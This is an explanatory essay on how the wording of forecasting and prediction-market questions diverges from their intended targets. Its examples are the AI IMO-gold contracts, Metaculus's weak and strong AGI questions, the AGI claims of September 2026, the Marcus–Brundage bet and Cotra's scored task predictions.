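The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons. He pointed out that students would also do far better if a team leader gave them extra days, rewrote the problems, let them work together, or submitted only the best of six attempts. Christiano's terms had already dealt with time, rewriting and the choice between attempts. They did less to address another of Tao's concerns, that teams which do badly can withdraw without telling anyone, because they allowed any number of companies to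 try and required only one success.

The platforms had all asked about AI and Olympiad gold, but the same July scores had different consequences under each set of terms.

| Question | Deciding clause | Did the July 2025 scores satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on the bet | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges success | Very probably, in traders' view: the price rose to 93% |
| Manifold, on public models | The public could use the model before the contest | No: resolved No on 29 July |
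| Polymarket | The Grand Challenge or the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize shows that an AI has won | No, in traders' view |
| Kalshi | The Grand Challenge or the AIMO grand prize "has been won" | No: a medal-level score wins neither |
| Metaculus | The AI is open-source | No: both models were private |

Under the first sentence of Polymarket's criteria, the market would resolve Yes if "any AI gets a gold medal", but the next sentences named the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as the resolution sources. About $1 million had been traded by the last trades in Struct's record, when Yes cost a tenth of a cent. Anyone who took that price as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability would have been badly wrong.

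Kalshi's wording narrowed from the headline to the rules summary to the full terms. The headline and rules summary of Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* both refer to a medal, but the summary adds that the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the firm behind the AIMO Prize, will verify it. The full terms, in Kalshi's *IMOAI*, don't mention a medal and pay only if the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize has been won.

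Neither company's private model was eligible for those prizes. The AIMO Prize exists to encourage open development, so its winner must share the model publicly as well as do well in an approved competition. The Grand Challenge required the AI to be open-sourced before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that this condition was "the sort of foolish little real-world obstacle" that stops people from recognizing a real capability. Polymarket and Kalshi later based their contracts on that condition.

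There was a reasonable case for using those sources, because an outside committee with published conditions is a better judge than a company grading its own work. The exchanges also wrote their rules without knowing whether the IMO would mark an AI's proofs. A fallback that accepted confirmation from the IMO itself would have let DeepMind's score count without relying on OpenAI's account of its own result.

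The second Manifold market shows an arbiter applying a rule according to its purpose. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required public access because its author wanted to keep information about the problems from reaching the model. The author resolved it No after an independent test in which no public model came close to gold. A trader then pointed to a new paper in which researchers got a gold-level score from an existing public model. The author replied that the researchers had given the model hints, and that it was too easy to steer a model towards the solutions once they had been published. But the author also set an unusually clear test of this judgment by offering to pay Yes bettors twice their lost winnings if the same prompts got those models gold or nearly gold on the 2026 problems.

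Metaculus asked a separate question about each target. In July 2025, according to Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), its forecasters expected a publicly available language model to win gold in January 2026 and an open-source AI to do so in June 2026. They gave the AIMO grand prize a 17% chance of being won in 2025. A reader could compare the three forecasts to tell how much of the expected delay came from waiting for companies to release their models.

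The open-source condition soon raised difficulties. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that anyone could download. Willison (2025) reported in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* that it had reached gold level on the 2025 problems. Whether it counts as "open-source" depends on whether the criterion requires only the finished model to be public, or the training data and code as well. The problems had also been online for four months by the time the model was released.

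### The same contract a year later

Polymarket offered the contract again for 2026 with the same wording. Yes was trading at 82 cents in June, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reported that Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores in July, the first by any AI. By August, the price of Yes on Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* had fallen to around 20 cents.

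AI had done better than the question required, but the forecast dropped by about 60 points. Traders had exchanged only about $10,000 in total, so a few people could have set both prices. Some traders may have expected an open model to win one of the prizes. Others had probably read only the headline, even though a contract with identical rules had become almost worthless the year before.

Open models were getting closer. Cline, which makes AI coding tools, reported in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) that a cheap downloadable model had scored 30 on the 2026 problems, one point above the gold cutoff. Other AI models graded the proofs, and Cline took the best of several attempts at each problem, a practice Tao had warned about. The model fully solved only three problems, so it would have scored 21 under Christiano's rule against partial credit.

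Even a contract that paid out on the 2025 scores would have been a weak proxy for mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far harder than anything an AI had solved. With a different set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold, or their results might have been much more informative. Christiano had anticipated this by making a separate forecast for the hardest problem, and his doubts about that problem proved correct.

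### Tampering, annulment and missing authors

When a question has a precisely named source, people also know what to tamper with. Soulja Boy's deleted tweets changed a count directly, and Coinbase's chief executive ended an earnings call by reading out words that traders had bet on, such as "Bitcoin" and "Staking". In a more serious case, Polymarket had agreed to use maps by the Institute for the Study of War to settle whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Hours before the deadline, someone edited the map to show the town as captured, though it wasn't. Polymarket resolved the market Yes, and the edit was then removed. The institute called the edit unapproved and dismissed a member of staff. A second source, or a requirement that the map stay unchanged for a few days, would have made this tampering much harder.

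If the criteria fail completely, a platform can annul the question, as Metaculus did with one on whether AI would beat the platform's own forecasters. The possibility of annulment affects forecasts even before a question is settled. Suppose a question has a 30% chance of a clean Yes, a 50% chance of a clean No and a 20% chance of annulment. Forecasters are scored only in the first two cases, so their best answer is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If the target has come true in every annulled case, in some form the question writer didn't foresee, its real probability is 30% plus 20%, or 50%. Questions about unfamiliar technology are especially prone to this error.

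Questions that rely on an arbiter also need a fallback in case the arbiter becomes unavailable. The creator of several Manifold markets on artificial general intelligence deleted their account, so the site's moderators had to choose a definition of the term. People who had traded on what they knew of the creator's views then had bets that depended on the moderators' views instead.

### Automated question writing

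Language models could do some of the drafting. Astral Codex Ten suggests training them on good sets of rules, because they can write out pages of edge cases that a person would find tedious. Bosse and colleagues have already built a system that writes and resolves questions, and nearly all of its questions were clear enough to settle.

Kalshi's Olympiad terms would probably pass a test of clarity too, because they name two prizes, a date and the bodies that award them, and anyone could check the answer. A test of relevance would have to compare the terms with what the asker wanted to know. One way to do this is to describe possible outcomes and check whether each would resolve the question as the asker intended. An unreleased model with a gold-level score is an obvious outcome to try, and Yudkowsky had pointed out the problem with it four years before the contest.

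## Reading a forecast on a proxy: the Metaculus AGI questions

Metaculus has run two questions on the arrival of AGI since 2020. Each produces a forecast of when a single AI system will meet four criteria, though people often quote the dates as forecasts of AGI itself.

### The two sets of criteria

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks the easier question. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) preserves an early version of the wording, which requires one AI system that can:

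- reliably pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
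- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", which rules out a bundle of specialist programs. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game.

Either a demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers can settle the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. The answer is the date when somebody first publicly described the successful system, which may already have passed.

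The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It also demands one unified system, which must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine, and both sides can send images and audio files as well as text;
- assemble a complicated scale model of a Ferrari from human-readable instructions, using suitable robotic hardware;
- average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject;
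- solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS on the first attempt.

### Where the weak criteria stand

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four weak criteria as met, with only the Atari game remaining. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

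The Turing test result is strong, but someone would have to decide whether it counts. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, last took place in 2019, and nobody ever won its silver medal. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, then say which was the person. The interrogators chose GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. PNAS published the work in May 2026, along with a replication using 15-minute chats.

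The Winograd criterion probably isn't delaying the question's resolution, because models later than GPT-3 are far stronger. Mollick's choice of GPT-3 was generous, though, since OpenAI's paper on that model reported about 78% on Winogrande, one of the data sets the question suggests.

Any recent model can do the SAT mathematics, but the criterion used to be harder to meet because developers also had to show that their model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams. One trader in a Manifold market on the same criteria, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, guessed that every current model had SAT questions in its training data and that nobody would bother to remove them. Metaculus still had the limit in its wording in March 2023 but had dropped it by 26 February 2026.

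The remaining criterion is Montezuma's Revenge. In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the game, and it reached level 3. Astra paused the game to think, so it isn't obvious how to count its hours of "real-time" play. The criterion also requires visiting all 24 rooms, and reaching level 3 doesn't by itself show that Astra did.

Mollick's list also names three models for three criteria, while the question requires a single system. A 2026 model could very likely do everything GPT-3 and GPT-4 did, but somebody has to demonstrate it or a developer has to vouch for it. Metaculus still listed the question as open at some point between mid-May and late October 2026. That listing may predate Krug's run, so we can't tell from it how forecasters reacted to the run.

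### How the dates moved

| When | Median, weak question | Median, strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Not yet open |
| Early 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| Start of 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 4 April 2030 (in February) |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | – |
| Mid-May to late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
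| November or early December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

The forecasts are spread widely around their medians. When the median for the weak question was 3 September 2027, the middle half of the probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The date also depends on which statistic is reported. Manifold's copy of the strong question shows an expected year of 2036. This is an average, so a small chance of a very late date pulls it well beyond the median.

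The fall from 2050 to 2026 is easy to explain, because language models improved enormously between 2020 and 2023. It is stranger that the weak median moved later by more than two years between early 2023 and March 2026, although AI kept improving. Todd found that most forecasters underestimated this improvement for part of that time.

The median may have moved to a later date because forecasters were applying the criteria literally and had noticed that nobody was trying to meet them, or because they had come to expect slower progress in AI. But a median can also move later without any forecaster changing their mind.

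At the start of 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave the weak question a 25% chance of resolving by 10 September 2025, a 50% chance by 11 December 2026 and a 75% chance by 5 October 2029. Suppose the first of those dates passes without a resolution. The new median is then the date that splits the remaining 75% of the probability in half, which is when the old forecast reached 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%. If the probability between the old median and October 2029 was evenly spread, the new median is May 2028. If more of it fell near the start, as it probably did, the new median is a few months earlier.

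The actual median at the end of October 2025 was 17 October 2027. Waiting therefore explains all of that year's delay in the median on the weak question, and forecasters may even have become slightly more optimistic.

The passage of time explains less of the change in the strong question's forecast. In February 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave the question a 25% chance of resolving by October 2026, a 50% chance by April 2030 and a 75% chance by April 2038. Eight months without resolution would have removed roughly a tenth of the probability, enough to move the median to 2031. The median moved to June 2033, so forecasters had probably also become more pessimistic.

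In 2026 both dates moved earlier, which the passage of time alone can't explain. The strong question doesn't involve an Atari game, so news about Montezuma's Revenge can't explain why its date moved too. The simplest explanation is that people's general view of AI changed. The end of the SAT limit might have helped move the weak question's date earlier, but the median was still April 2028 in March, after the limit had ended.

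### Letter or spirit?

The evidence on what forecasters have in mind is mixed. Traders in the Manifold market on "weak AGI" argued about Montezuma's Revenge, the SAT limit and the meaning of a unified system, so some people read the criteria closely. On the Metaculus page for the strong question, the "key factors" that users suggest include an AI bubble bursting, a war over Taiwan and a new forecast of an intelligence explosion. None of those near the top mentions robots or model cars. These lists are weak evidence, though, because users also vote for jokes.

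Two other numbers on Metaculus make it hard to believe that forecasters treat the strong question as a general forecast of AGI. Metaculus users expected the first superintelligent AI to arrive a median of 28.1 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, about ten months before the strong question's median at the time, so the forecasts, taken at face value, put superintelligence before general AI.

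This makes sense if forecasters are applying the resolution criteria literally, since a superintelligent system could exist for some time before anyone had it build a model Ferrari, but it makes little sense if they are forecasting AGI in the usual sense. However, only 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,900 for the strong question, and the two groups may simply disagree. Adding medians is also only a rough calculation.

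Critics of the questions argue that nobody knows which of the two a typical forecaster is doing, and that the tests could mislead in either direction. Most of the tests are short, so an AI could pass all of them and still be unable to replace an office worker, whose projects run for weeks. A very capable AI might also never pass. Commercial chatbots reveal that they are machines by refusing certain requests, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. A company has little reason to build a version that doesn't refuse, and the questions resolve only when a system that passes exists. The strong question adds a manual task, so it could stay open after AI had automated all office work.

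Speech may also be a problem for a system, since the strong question allows audio files and a judge who suspects a machine can ask for a recording. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation and found that judges thought the most convincing system in English was a person 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real speakers. The systems included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old, so newer ones may do much better.

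A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, covers the possibility that a system could meet the strong question's criteria without being AGI. It will resolve after the strong question does, based on whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. The creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might meet the criteria. The market stood at 76% in April 2026, but this is weak evidence because the market had very few traders and depends on one person's feelings about a system that doesn't exist yet.

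The main argument for the Metaculus questions is that people can score them. In early 2023 the median forecast on the weak AGI question was January 2026, and that month passed without a resolution. People can check exactly what the forecasters expected against what had happened by then. One late result doesn't show that the crowd was badly calibrated, since a median leaves half the probability for later dates. Fixed criteria also let people compare a forecast from 2020 with one from 2026. Removing the SAT limit weakens this argument a little, because forecasts made before and after the change concern slightly different tests.

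### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters on 3 September 2026 that he thought the company had reached AGI with GPT-6 Astra, though he left others to decide for themselves. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived."

Huang gave no definition. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he didn't mention that standard in September, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Accounts of Brockman's claim differ. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), he named no particular definition or test either. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that he was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, which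 describes systems generally smarter than humans. That definition would still need a test before anyone could settle whether his claim was true.

Both men had a commercial interest. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and sold the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. This doesn't make them wrong, and by some definitions AGI may have arrived before they made their claims. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models because they could do an open-ended range of things. Others in the article think today's systems still lack creativity or learn too inefficiently to qualify.

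Forrester, a research and advisory firm, at least wrote down its definition of AGI in advance, in August 2025. The definition was based on three abilities: learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester judged that Astra met its standard for the first of four stages. Readers may find this generous, since Forrester admits that what Astra learns disappears at the end of a session, but they can compare the judgment with the written definition.

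### The ten-task bet

The AI critic Gary Marcus replied to Huang by pointing to a test that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had agreed on in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the test's ten tasks, and the two agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it can't.

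An ordinary adult might do four of the tasks, such as following a new film or learning a new video game. Writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code require an expert. The last four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

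The bet addresses some of the weaknesses of the Metaculus questions. Its judges have broad discretion and decide whether a task is feasible at modest cost, so a task can count even if no company has attempted it. The bet allows some tailoring to each task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't qualify. Because the judges have so much discretion, bettors must partly predict their decisions, such as whether a screenplay is "Oscar-caliber", which is a much less clear standard than a 90% score.

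The threshold is also very high. An AI that managed all the ordinary and expert tasks would have completed six. Converting proofs would make seven, so it would still need one more: a book, a screenplay or a discovery at the highest level. A reader commented under the bet that those three were closer to superintelligence, and Forrester later made a similar complaint. Roytburg's article presented the list as a way of making "a well-educated adult" concrete, but that can't be right for tasks that very few adults could do.

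On the day of the release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. A few days later, according to the automated news summary *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, he credited Astra with one or two. The proof task looks like the best candidate, since OpenAI had just used Astra to formalize and verify a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. But one such result isn't enough, because the bet requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

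### Tasks that are easy to specify

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions about AI tasks for the end of 2026 and scored them early, on 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Five were about tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing, and five were about harder tasks she gave about a 20% chance.

| Area | Task at 80% | Status | Task at 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
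| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 | Far from it |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not yet |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not yet |
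| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The mathematics paper shows how a proxy can lag behind its target. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, so Cotra at first thought this prediction had clearly come true. Several people then told her that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper unaided. She had mainly been thinking about the mathematics, so she judged that AI had met the prediction "in spirit". She added that, read literally, it might still be unmet at the end of the year.

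The birthday party was unclear for another reason. Cotra thought an AI might already be able to organize one, but only with more setup and expense than anyone would want for a child's party. Nobody had documented a success, but one of the two AI models that helped with the scoring rated it likely that one had occurred.

Overall, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. But she didn't think this should automatically raise her probability of more extreme events, such as the full automation of AI research. One reason she gave, in a footnote, was that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI.

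This bias affects most proxy questions about AI. Question writers want tasks with a clear test of success, and developers can use the same kind of test to train a model by letting it try repeatedly and rewarding the attempts that pass. Marcus also expected Astra to do best in areas where answers can be checked. Organizing a wedding has no such test, and it involves late replies, unreliable suppliers and relatives who won't sit together. AI may therefore complete a list of well-specified tasks years before it can do the rest of the job.

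### Checking a date before using it

Anyone using one of these dates should first check the current criteria, since the weak question has already lost one, and then find the criterion that is delaying resolution. For the weak question, it is Montezuma's Revenge, along with the need for someone to show that a single system can do all the tasks. For the strong question, it is probably the model car or the two-hour Turing test, because MMLU and APPS are ordinary benchmarks of the kind that models quickly master.

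The reader can then ask which way the proxy is likely to diverge from their own target. For someone planning for the loss of office jobs, the strong question may resolve too late, because an AI could do that work without any robotic ability. It may resolve too early for a factory owner, since one successful demonstration with a model Ferrari would satisfy the robotics criterion, and robots might still be years away from reliable work on an assembly line.
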